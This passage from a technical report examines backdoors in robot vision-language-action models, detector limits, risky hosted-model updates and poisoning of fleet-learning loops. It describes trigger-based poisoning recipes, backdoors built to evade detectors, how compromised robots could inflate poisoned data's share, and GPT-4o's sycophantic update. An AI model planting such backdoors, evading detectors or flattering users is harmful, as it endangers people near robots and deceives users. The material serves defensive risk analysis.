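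*FlowHijack* argues that attackers can't easily add words to a user's instruction unnoticed. This is probably less of an obstacle when one planning model writes the instructions for every robot in a fleet. A trigger phrase in those instructions would also activate the backdoor in every robot at about the same time, whereas a physical trigger such as a mug affects only the robots that see it.

### BadVLA and the fine-tuning dispute

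*BadVLA* (2025) describes the first backdoor designed specifically for VLAs. Its tests were all in simulation, mainly with OpenVLA on LIBERO, a standard set of household and tabletop tasks. The attacker runs the training, as a dishonest training service could. In the first stage, the attacker trains the part of the model that processes images so that adding the trigger to a scene greatly changes its internal values. On a scale where 1 means the values with and without the trigger point the same way, their similarity fell from 0.98 to 0.21. In the second stage, the attacker freezes that part and trains the rest on clean data only.

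The rest of the model therefore never learns how to handle the strange values. When the trigger appears, the arm starts normally, drifts off course and fails. No demonstration contains a false movement, so this attack has no poisoning rate. With a red mug as the trigger, the model completed 95–100% of tasks when the mug was absent and 0–5% when it was present. The clean model completed 93–97% with the mug in view.

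*BadVLA* also reports that the backdoor survived fine-tuning on other tasks, with average attack success of 91–98%. Zhou and colleagues dispute this. They assume an attacker who controls the base model only until its release. When they fine-tuned poisoned models on clean data, as a customer would, the BadVLA backdoor lost most of its effect, while their own remained nearly as effective as before.

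| Model and test | Attack success of *BadVLA* after clean fine-tuning | Attack success of Zhou and colleagues' backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, simulation | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, simulation | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA variant, real arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

Zhou and colleagues' backdoor lasts because they placed it only in the parts of a VLA that process images and language, which fine-tuning changes 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that output movements. When they put it in the movement parts instead, fine-tuning erased most of it and attack success fell to 10.8%. They ran BadVLA as a comparison for their own method, so they may not have got the best performance from it, but both results show that at least some backdoors survive a customer's fine-tuning.

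The real-arm figure needs care. Both papers calculate

attack success = (1 − a / b) × (c / d)

where a and b are the success rates of the poisoned and the clean model with the trigger present, and c and d are the same rates without it. When the arm had to knock over an object, the rates were 8%, 45%, 44% and 46%, which gives about 79%. The clean model thus failed more than half of its attempts at this task, and it failed about 70% of them across all three tasks. A commercial robot would have to work far better than that, and nobody can tell from these tests how the backdoor would behave in one.

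### Two demonstrations in 202

In the newest experiment, Huang, Chen and colleagues (*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, 2026) tried to make the robot complete a task chosen by the attacker, which is harder than making it fail. They poisoned 1% of the demonstrations so that, whatever the instruction, the robot would pick up the trigger object and put it on a plate. In simulation, across four VLAs including π0 and π0.5, the robot did this in 78.2% of attempts with the trigger. Success on normal tasks was 3.8 percentage points below published figures for clean models.

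They then fine-tuned π0.5 for a six-jointed arm, with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks. When a blue cup was in the scene, the arm put it on the plate in 46 of 80 attempts and failed its assigned task in 72 of 80. Without the cup, it completed its assigned task in 48 of 80 attempts, compared with 50 of 80 for a clean model.

Besides slipping two recordings into the dataset, the attacker in this experiment ran the training, adjusted the trigger object's appearance to suit the model, and kept the clean data from overwriting what the poisoned data had taught it. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone who can add two recordings can steer a robot. In one simulated test, the robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of attempts with the adjusted object and 20.4% with the unadjusted one. Huang and colleagues also tested an older attack that mixes 1%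 of poisoned demonstrations into normal training. Under that attack, the robot completed the attacker's task in 8–17% of attempts, depending on the model, but failed its assigned task in 73–94%. Someone who can only contribute data may therefore be able to stop a robot from doing its work, but will have much more trouble choosing what it does instead.

In the same simulated test, 5,000 more training steps on clean data only reduced the attacker's success rate from 86.4% to 73.4%. The robot's normal success rate also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so some of the reduction may be because the robot performed worse overall.

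### 250 documents

A large dataset may not dilute a few poisoned recordings, judging by research on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each of which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

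At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise the model, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

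Poisoning one per cent of OpenVLA's 970,000 recordings would take 9,700 recordings, which few outsiders could supply. If 250 were enough for robot data too, a single contractor could supply them. Huang and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle whether they would be enough, because it reports poisoning as a share of the data and doesn't test whether a fixed number still works as the clean data grows.

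Poisoning may work differently on robot models. Anyone can put text on the web, but recording a robot demonstration takes a robot, and a developer can keep track of who recorded it. Anthropic says the result concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Producing gibberish is easier to learn than moving a cup to a plate, which takes many correct actions in a row. Souly and colleagues didn't test complex behaviours, or whether the backdoors survive the safety training that language models normally receive afterwards. In some of their tests, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. They also didn't show that poisoned text can change how a robot moves after developers build a VLA on the language model. Zhou and colleagues found that the language part barely changes in fine-tuning, which makes this a reasonable worry, but they planted their backdoor with robot demonstrations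 rather than text.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers normally test a checkpoint by running it on typical tasks and counting successes. A poisoned checkpoint does nearly as well as a clean one on these tests. In Huang and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, the poisoned model succeeded 60% of the time and the clean one 62.5%. A developer would need roughly 6,000 attempts with each model to distinguish those rates reliably, and a small drop can have many causes other than poisoning.

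Varying the test scenes helps less than it seems. Suppose a developer runs 500 varied tests of a model that normally fails 5% of the time, and the trigger object appears in one scene out of 200. The developer expects 25 failures and sees about 27, a difference that could easily be chance. If the trigger appears in one scene out of 100,000, there is about a one in 200 chance that any of the tests includes it. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each do 1,000 tasks a day would encounter that trigger about ten times a day.

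### Detectors and their limits

Since testers can't try every trigger, researchers have looked for signs of a backdoor in the input, the weights and the running model. Compressing or blurring the camera images does little to stop an attack. Zhou and colleagues' backdoor still had an 87.5% attack success rate after heavy compression, because a trigger object such as a mug is still recognisable in a degraded image. Resetting 20% of the model's components that looked suspicious left the success rate at 90.4%.

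Watching the model's internal values while it runs works better. Fu and colleagues' detector, TrustVLA, looks for a small patch of the image with an unusually strong influence on the model, then checks whether covering it returns the internal values to normal. *TMT* (2026) presents a detector that learns from normal runs what the model's internal values look like and how they change from one layer to the next. It raises an alarm when either departs too far from normal. TMT's developers fitted both detectors on three simulated tasks and tested them on others against three known backdoors.

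| Effect of the backdoor | *TMT*: caught | False alarms | Fu and colleagues: caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task fails (BadVLA) | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| The robot pursues another goal | 83.4% | 8.6% | 18% | 50.9% |
| The gripper opens | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A robot that pursues the wrong goal is hard to catch because each of its movements looks normal. The TMT figures also depend on the detector having already flagged the backdoor once on a familiar task, after which it chooses the layers to watch. Without that step, it caught only 15.2% of the gripper attacks on new tasks. It raised the alarm an average of 5.7 requests after the trigger appeared, or nearly three seconds at two requests a second. *TMT* gives the example of a robot dropping a knife, which takes much less time.

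False alarms are a bigger problem for a fleet. In the example above, where ten of the million daily tasks are triggered, a detector with the middle row's rates would catch about eight of the ten and raise about 85,700 false alarms. The operator could set a higher threshold, but would then miss more attacks.

In a test on a real robot arm, TMT caught every attack and raised no false alarms. However, so did a simple general-purpose method that had caught under 1% of similar attacks in simulation, which suggests that the test was easy. The test also included only 60 normal runs, so TMT's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%.

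Attackers can also adapt their backdoors to evade detection. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes backdoors that need several triggers or that a particular instruction can suppress. These cut one standard detector's hit rate from 96–98% to 1–18% without affecting the models' normal performance.

The detector in *TMT* needs the model's internal values, but a hosted service normally sends customers only action chunks. The provider would have to run the detector, and an insider who planted the backdoor might be able to switch it off. *TMT* also tests a repair that trains a copy of the poisoned model to output the same actions whether or not the trigger is in view. This raised success with the trigger present from almost zero to 92–96%, but the developer must already know what the trigger is to record matching scenes with and without it.

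## How an ordinary model update changes every robot

Most changes to a hosted model are ordinary updates rather than attacks. When a provider releases a better checkpoint or switches to a cheaper way of running the old one, every connected robot may move differently starting with its next action chunk. The customer's own software stays the same, so the first sign of the change may be a robot doing a familiar task differently.

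### What can change behind the same name

A provider can change a model's answers without retraining it, for example by storing each weight in fewer bits. The weights of π0 take up about 6.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 1.7 at four bits, so a GPU can hold more copies of the four-bit version. The rounding changes the weights slightly. In most scenes the arm will probably move almost as before, but where two movements were almost equally likely, such as passing a cup on the left or the right, rounding can change which one the model chooses.

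A planning model's behavior also depends on its system prompt, the text that a developer or provider puts before every request. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep the model's messages short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Its engineers later ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it. A robot's planner under a similar limit might leave out the words that tell a VLA which of two boxes to lift.

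Bugs in the serving software can also change the answers, as can retiring a version, which forces customers onto a newer one. A customer's protection depends partly on whether its requests use a pinned model name, which refers to one version, or a floating name, which refers to whichever version the provider currently serves under it.

| What changes | Does a pinned name protect the customer? |
|---|---|
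| Checkpoint | Yes, until the provider retires the old one |
| Numerical precision | Only if the provider counts the change as a new version |
| System prompt | Yes if the customer writes it, otherwise only if the provider counts it as part of the version |
| Serving software | No |
| Retirement of the version | No |

### Google's retirement dates

Google advises developers to use a specific stable version in production. It also offers floating names that end in "latest", and promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind one. According to its release notes, Google moved gemini-flash-latest to a different model in January 2026 and again in May.

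The Gemini Robotics-ER planning models have pinned names, but Google classes them as previews, which it can withdraw at two weeks' notice. The release notes and Google's *Gemini deprecations* give these dates:

| Version | Released | Shutdown announced | Shutdown date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER 1.5 | 25 September 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 16 days |
| ER 1.6 | 14 April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 32 days |

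ER 1.6 was available for about four and a half months. On 1 June, Google still listed no shutdown date for it. On Google's cloud platform, a request that names a retired model typically gets an error, according to Google's *Model versions*. Every robot in a fleet that still used the old name would lose its planner on the same day.

Changing versions takes little programming. Google tells ER 1.6 users to replace the model name in their calls (*Gemini Robotics ER*). Testing the new version is harder. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 beats ER 1.6 on average, for example at judging how far a task has progressed, where ER 2 is right 57.4% of the time. But a customer can't learn from an average which scenes ER 1.6 judged correctly and ER 2 gets wrong.

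Google has handled some of its general models differently. On 8 October 2026 it began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it had used as an example of a stable name, to 3.6 Flash. From 1 December, it will send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements. That move also changes how function calls work, and planning models use these calls to command robots. Google's notes up to 12 November list no such rerouting for the Robotics-ER models.

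A fleet with a good safe stop is probably better off with the error, because somebody will notice it within minutes. If the planner is rerouted, every robot keeps acting on decisions that nobody has tested. In the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer complained that Google was withdrawing the only version that did a particular task reliably, and that a newer model got it wrong 90% of the time. This is one person's account, and the task had nothing to do with robots.

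### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented faults of this kind come from hosted language models. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of the model's launch, then rolled out another on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

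By Sunday, three days after the first users received the new version, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and on Monday started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The new version had gone to everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't publish the share of users affected, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's total at 500 million people a week.

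OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes that together the changes weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users had also tried the new version and liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the numbers were good. A robot operator could make the same mistake if it counts finished tasks in a trial but doesn't record how close the arm came to people. The operator also couldn't quickly patch the system prompt, as OpenAI did, because a VLA normally doesn't have one.

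### Anthropic's three serving bugs

In August 2025 Anthropic's Claude models started giving worse answers because of three overlapping bugs in the software and hardware settings used to run them (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

| Fault | Began | Main fix |
|---|---|---|
| The service sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 4 September |
| A wrong setting on some servers produced stray characters, such as Thai in English answers | 25 August | 2 September |
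| A compiler bug (a compiler translates programs into chip instructions) sometimes made the model skip its most probable next word | 25–26 August | 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The fault affected at most 0.18% of requests made to the same model through Amazon's cloud.

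Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and didn't start investigating until late in the month. It had tested its changes on benchmarks and released them to small groups first, but these checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and can still reach the right answer. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with an ordinary load-balancing change.

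A VLA can recover in a similar way, since it sends a new chunk about half a second after a bad one. The success rate may barely change, even though a bad chunk next to a person can cause an injury before its replacement arrives. If 0.8% of chunks were bad, a robot making two requests a second would get one about every minute. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server tended to stay on it. With the same routing, a few robots in a fleet would behave badly all day while most worked normally, and a technician might well start by checking the cameras and joints of the few.

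The compiler bug is the hardest of the three to find by testing. Parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and could identify different words as the most probable. A December 2024 patch hid another fault until Anthropic removed the patch. That fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a test robot with a server to itself might never trigger such a bug, even if a full fleet would trigger it every working day.

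### Better on average, worse in some scenes

Laboratory comparisons show that an improved robot model can get worse in particular scenes. *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that edits a model's weights directly to correct one kind of failure, and reports which scenes each edit fixed and which it broke.

| Task | Scenes | Success before | Success after | Fixed | Broken |
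|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 200 | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
| Bell | 300 | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Basket | 505 | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |

On the hammer and basket tasks, the better model failed in about one in nine of the scenes that the old one had solved. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since the same model can fail a scene it solved before. Nothing suggests that the new failures were dangerous. But for a customer whose workplace resembled the 37 basket scenes that only the old model solved, the update would have made the robot worse, even though it raised the average success rate by almost 17 percentage points.

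A change to a model can also alter how a robot moves without affecting its success rate, so a test that counts only successes would miss it. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports a real-robot test that restricted which layers of π0.5 the movement-generating part could draw on. The original model succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts and the modified model in 67, which is not a significant difference. The typical successful attempt, however, took 26.5 seconds instead of 34.9. The modified model may have hesitated less, but if the arm followed the same path and the time saved did not come from shorter pauses, it moved about 32% faster and would hit an obstacle with about 73% more energy.

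An update can greatly raise a fleet's success rate and still introduce a rare danger. In a fleet that does a million tasks a day, raising success from 90% to 95% adds 50,000 completed tasks. Suppose the same update also makes a robot's arm swing through the space where a worker stands once in 100,000 tasks. That is ten dangerous swings a day, but they change the success rate by at most a thousandth of a percentage point. This can happen because training reduces the average error over the recordings, so better movements in thousands of common scenes can outweigh a much worse one in a scene that hardly appears.

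### Staged release and its arithmetic

In a staged release, the operator sends the update to a small part of the fleet and extends it to more robots only if nothing goes wrong. With a hosted model, the gateway can route a chosen group of robots to the new checkpoint. It should assign each robot to one checkpoint rather than route each request separately, because a robot that alternated between two checkpoints might get half of one plan and half of another.

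The length of the trial depends on how rare a fault the operator wants to rule out. If a fault occurs on average once every M robot-hours, then

chance of no fault in T robot-hours = e^(−T/M)

If a fault occurs on average once every M robot-hours, the chance of seeing none in T robot-hours falls to 5% when T is about three times M. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs less than once in 10,000 robot-hours, the operator needs about 30,000 robot-hours without one. Fifty robots take 25 days to log those hours if they work around the clock, or 75 days on eight-hour shifts. A fleet of 5,000 takes six hours, but every robot in it is exposed to the update. If one fault occurs during the trial, the requirement rises to about 47,000 robot-hours.

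The 16 days' notice for ER 1.5 was too short to complete a trial on 50 robots. A customer would have needed nearly 80 robots running day and night from the day of the announcement.

A fault that really does occur once in 10,000 hours will appear about three times in 30,000 hours, whether 50 robots collect them or 5,000. Starting small mainly limits the damage from more frequent faults while people are still working out what is wrong:

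faults before rollback = robots exposed × hours until rollback / M

If an update causes one fault every 100 robot-hours and is rolled back after a day, it produces 12 faults across 50 robots and 1,200 across 5,000. Operators can therefore expand a release quickly at first and use each step to rule out rarer faults.

| Robots on the new version | Time | Robot-hours | Fault rate that a clean run rules out |
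|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | 1,200 | Once in 400 hours or more often |
| 500 | 1 day | 12,000 | Once in 4,000 hours or more often |
| 5,000 | 6 hours | 30,000 | Once in 10,000 hours or more often |

The whole release takes just over two days, so everyone is exposed before the rarest faults have time to appear. This may be acceptable for laundry, but an operator whose robots share a floor with people should stay longer at 50.

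The formula also assumes that the first robots face the same scenes as the rest. Fifty robots in one warehouse can't reveal a fault that depends on another site's lighting or grippers, so the operator has to spread the first group across sites.

### Shadow running, regression suites and rollback

Shadow running tests a new checkpoint on live scenes without letting it control the robots. The server sends each robot's images to both checkpoints, the robot carries out only the old checkpoint's action chunk, and the operator compares the two chunks. The operator also has to run the old checkpoint twice to learn how much its outputs normally vary. The test exposes nobody to the new movements, but running the new checkpoint on every request doubles the number of GPUs the fleet needs.

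It also can't follow the new checkpoint's plan beyond one chunk. If the new model would have approached a cup from the other side, the next picture still shows the arm where the old model put it, so the operator never finds out whether the new approach would have knocked the cup over.

A regression suite, a fixed set of tasks that the developer repeats with every new version, shows what happens when a real robot carries out the plan, but confirming that a failure is rare takes many attempts. *SC3-Eval* (2026) compares seven checkpoints of π0.5 on a physical robot, from 36 or 37 matched starting positions each. Even 37 successes out of 37 would show only that a checkpoint's failure rate is below about 8%. To show that a dangerous movement occurs less than once in 100,000 tasks, a developer needs 300,000 attempts without one. At 20 seconds each, the longest attempt that *SC3-Eval* allows, these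 could take one robot up to 69 days of continuous running, plus the time to put the objects back.

The result also depends on what counts as success in the suite. One of those checkpoints followed the instruction in 94.6% of attempts, lifted the object in 61% and placed it correctly in 12.6%. Confirming a small improvement takes far more attempts. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) used 765 pairs of attempts to confirm that an edited π0.5 had improved from 86.3% to 89.4%.

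Simulation allows more attempts but has its own weaknesses. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examines the programs that decide whether a simulated attempt succeeded. The original checkers ended an attempt at the first sign of success, so they did not record what the robot would have done next. When the researchers let the attempts continue and used corrected checkers, successes fell on seven of eight tasks and rose on the other. An average over tasks hides such opposite errors. Static scenes are another weakness. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tests fourteen robot models on scenes that change partway through a task, and the change caused failures in 20.8% to 56.1% of the attempts that had succeeded without it. A suite of static scenes would miss an update that made robots worse at handling such changes.

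With automatic rollback, software returns the fleet to the earlier checkpoint when a measurement, such as the number of safe stops per hour, passes a set limit. The switch can be quick, but it depends on the measurement rising when the model gets worse, and an update can make the measurement less sensitive to failures. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) describes programs that detect a robot model's failures and recover from them. These programs caught at least 94% of failures in the model version they were built for, but only 54–72% after the model improved, because the new version failed in different ways.

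Rolling back to an older checkpoint also fails if the fault lies elsewhere. It wouldn't have fixed any of Anthropic's three bugs, which were in the serving system. The operator has to be able to reverse changes to routing, precision, compilers and prompts too, and to know which of them changed on the day the trouble began. Rollback also requires the earlier version to still be available. If Google kept to its announced date for retiring ER 1.6, a customer who moved to ER 2 and found a problem in September 2026 could no longer go back.

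## Retraining one shared model on data from the whole fleet

In fleet learning, robots that share a model record their work, the developer retrains the model on the recordings, and every robot receives the updated model. All the robots can then benefit from one robot's experience with an awkward box, but a bad recording can also affect the whole fleet.

Early versions depended heavily on people. In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), from the University of California, Berkeley, a small group of people supervised many robots, and the shared model learned from their corrections. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) combined such corrections with the robots' own attempts, and its 16 two-armed robots averaged a 95% success rate on eight tasks. Both methods need more supervisors as the fleet grows.

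### Ninety-six robots and one model

In October 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI tried to do without most of those corrections (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Learning from Fleet Experience*). They used up to 96 of AgiBot's two-armed G2 robots, which reached π0 on cloud servers over one dedicated link. For each task, people first trained the model with demonstrations and by taking over when a robot went wrong. After that, the loop ran as follows.

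1. A robot attempts the task with action chunks from the cloud, and its computer records the images, joint readings and actions.
2. An operator marks the attempt as a success or a failure and resets the scene. The computer then uploads the whole attempt, about 1.6 gigabytes for the longest task.
3. The training system stores the successful attempts. From each failure it takes about three seconds shortly before the end, and searches the stored successes for moments with similar images and joint positions.
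4. It picks the ten successful attempts with the closest matches and trains on those moments more often. The model copies actions only from successes.
5. After every 500 training steps, the cloud servers load the new weights, and the robots' next chunks come from them.

If a robot fails to fit the lid on a phone box, for example, the search finds attempts in which robots fitted it from a similar position. Each search changes the weight that decides how often the model trains on a stored action chunk:

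new weight = 0.88 × old weight + overlap with the matching moments

A recurring problem therefore keeps its influence. If ten searches in a row don't match a chunk, its weight falls to about 28% of what it was.

The researchers tested the results on two G2 robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 attempts each. They also had six people do the tasks by remote control.

| Task | Robots in training | Before the loop | After | People by remote control |
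|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put two roses and a leaf in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Plug in a charger and unplug a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Screw a stool together | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Pack a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

Fleet size mattered a great deal for phone packing, which takes two to three minutes:

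| Robots in training | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, the retraining loop lowered the model's success rate below its initial 79.2%. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also supplied more data, and the study can't separate the benefit of more robots from the benefit of more data. The difference between 64 and 96 robots was four successes in 120, which could be due to chance.

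These are strong results for real robots, but the fleet worked at a single site with staff on hand, and each model did one task. Yu and colleagues don't describe testing new weights before the robots used them, although operators watched for danger. If training ran for the planned 10,000 steps, the fleet received about 20 versions in seven to eight hours, and each version controlled the robots for at most 36 robot-hours. By the formula for staged releases, 36 robot-hours without a fault would rule out only faults that occur more often than about once in 12 robot-hours.

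### Restarting robots one at a time

A loop this large has to keep running while individual robots fail. During the 96-robot run, which lasted most of a day, the team recorded 30 faults on 22 robots. About two-thirds began with a computing or network problem.

The control software, HotSwarm, gives each robot's program its own identity. If a program stops responding, HotSwarm ends it, even though it may only be slow, because it could start responding again and send data alongside its replacement. HotSwarm then starts a new program for the same robot and rebuilds the connections. The new program rejects any action that the cloud computed for the old one, since it could move the arm based on a scene that no longer exists. The robot resumes once an operator has reset its workspace.

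The fleet lost 1.3% of its working time to faults. The researchers calculate that if every fault had forced the whole system to restart for ten minutes, the robots would have been available only 68.5% of the time. With 1,024 robots, availability would be about 17%.

The calculation covers faults in individual robots but leaves out failures of the cloud servers or the link, which would have stopped all 96 robots. The run did include a small common-cause failure, in which four robots stopped within two minutes of one another when host memory ran out and didn't return that day.

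### π\*0.6 and human corrections

Physical Intelligence's version of the loop keeps people more involved. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a VLA that learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections by people who take over during an attempt. Human raters label each attempt as a success or failure, and a second model learns from these labels to predict how far a robot is from finishing. The training system uses those predictions to mark each action as better or worse than a standard set for the task. The VLA trains on all the actions with their marks, and in deployment it is told to produce the better kind.

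On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, learning from the robots' own work more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. But in box assembly, boxes per hour fell after the first round and rose well above the starting level only after the second. Each round used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections.

Yu and colleagues compared their method with their own adaptation of Physical Intelligence's method, which reached 75.0% on phone packing, 23 percentage points below theirs. That gap probably overstates the difference between the methods, because Yu and colleagues ran one round, whereas Physical Intelligence ran two on the box task.

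Physical Intelligence also collects data in batches, which leaves time to test a model before release. In each round it restarts training from the original pretrained checkpoint, because this helped prevent drift over several rounds. The 96-robot system kept updating the same weights and didn't carry the human demonstrations over to its store of examples.

### How the loop spreads mistakes

Errors in the success labels go straight into the training data. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one day, so if operators mislabelled one attempt in 100, about 98 labels would be wrong. The search for similar moments could make this worse because it retrieves successes that resemble a failure, and a failure mislabelled as a success is likely to be among the closest matches. Yu and colleagues don't report how often their operators mislabelled an attempt.

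Human corrections can be wrong too. Amin and colleagues always mark them as good, assuming the expert acts correctly. In the 96-robot study, one of the six remote operators packed the phone correctly in only five of 20 attempts, while two others did so in 19.

An attempt can be correctly labeled a success and still include a dangerous movement. The scoring rules for the stool task count poking the table as a failure, but none of the published rules for the five tasks covers how close an arm comes to a person. If a robot's successful attempts often include an unsafe movement, retraining the shared model on them will spread that movement to the other robots.

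Training on the model's own successes can also make it less capable. When the researchers switched off the search and trained on successful attempts chosen at random, the 16-robot model fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. This data contains many examples of what the model already does well and few of what it does poorly.

Training on data from a single robot can do even more damage. In the earlier stage, when people took over from robots that went wrong, the researchers trained the model on corrections from one robot, and success at stool assembly fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. With corrections from four robots, it rose to 80.0%. The researchers suspect that the model had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. A similar imbalance could arise in a commercial fleet if one customer owns most of the robots. Even in the 96-robot run, attempts were uneven, ranging from 45 to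 222 per robot.

Customers' data can also reach the base model. Physical Intelligence has included Ultra's recordings, as well as Weave's, in its broad training, and Ultra's robots packed more items per hour as a result. Physical Intelligence hasn't said whether its other customers use the same base model. If they do, a bad recording from a warehouse could affect a robot in a laundromat.

### One per cent of the robots, ten per cent of the examples

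An attacker who hacks a robot can make it send false recordings. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested how few of these it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained a small VLA on 320 recordings of a real arm placing a Lego brick on a square, plus three false ones in which a made-up word came before the instruction and the arm held one fixed position. The model failed in all 90 attempts that included the word. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, as did a model trained without the false recordings.

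Adding one false recording to the training data cut the model's success rate to 6.7% when the trigger word was present, but the word alone reduced the success rate of a model trained only on clean recordings to 27.8%. The test covered one task and one model. However, an attacker wouldn't need a robot, because the false recordings reused images from clean ones.

In the 96-robot loop, an operator would mark an attempt with a motionless arm as a failure, so the model wouldn't learn to copy it. To get the model to copy a bad movement, an attacker would have to forge the label or hide the movement in a successful attempt. False failures could still do harm, because training uses failures to determine which successes to emphasize most.

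The number of false recordings also depends on how the developer selects data. Most recordings show routine work, so a developer may prefer unusual ones. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 robots that each upload 200 recordings a day, and an attacker controls ten of the robots.

| | 990 ordinary robots | 10 compromised robots |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings per day | 198,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that looks unusual | 1% | 11% |
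| Selected for training | 1,980 | 220 |
| Share of the selected examples | 90% | 10% |

In general,

share of selected examples = q × w / (q × w + 1 − q)

where q is the share of robots that the attacker controls and w is how many times as likely their recordings are to be selected. Here q is 0.01 and w is 11. The ten robots do ordinary work 89% of the time, so they don't look obviously broken.

Ten per cent is well above the 1% that Bühler and Schutera used, and above the roughly 2.3% that *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) found was enough to create a strong backdoor in models that copy demonstrations. Even without an attacker, ten robots with scratched cameras would get the same extra influence if their recordings looked unusual.

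### Caps, records and tests

The simplest protection is to cap the number of selected examples from each robot. In the example, an ordinary robot supplies two a day on average and a compromised one supplies 22. With a cap of four, the compromised robots supply 40 examples instead of 220, which is about 2% of the total. If the ordinary robots' numbers vary by chance, the cap removes only about 4% of their examples. The developer has to apply the cap after selection, because all the robots upload the same amount.

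The calculation is only arithmetic, and the 96-robot study didn't test a per-robot cap. An attacker who controls a whole site could get around such a cap, so the developer also needs limits per site and per customer. Caps can also exclude the most useful training data, which may come from a robot that keeps meeting a new problem.

The developer also needs to record where each example came from, including the robot, site, model version and person who labelled it. Bühler and Schutera argue for such records in open robotics, where strangers contribute data. At their 1% rate, poisoning LeRobot's community collection of 22,900 recordings would take about 230 false recordings, although they didn't test whether the attack works at that scale. The 96-robot system already labels each upload with an identity to avoid mixing up data after a restart. A security team could use similar labels to find everything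 a hacked robot had sent.

Deleting those recordings doesn't remove their effect on the weights, so the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before the attack and retrain without them. This is easier with Physical Intelligence's method, which already returns to the pretrained checkpoint in every round.

Tests on real robots that supplied no data can reveal that a model has adapted too closely to the training fleet. But phone packing succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 94% to 99.5%. Such tests would also miss a backdoor unless they included the trigger.

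### Federated learning

Developers can also leave the recordings where the robots made them. In federated learning, a server sends the current weights to every site, each site trains on its own recordings and sends back the changes, and the server averages them. *FedVLA* (2025) gives privacy as a reason for this approach, since recordings from people's homes can reveal sensitive information.

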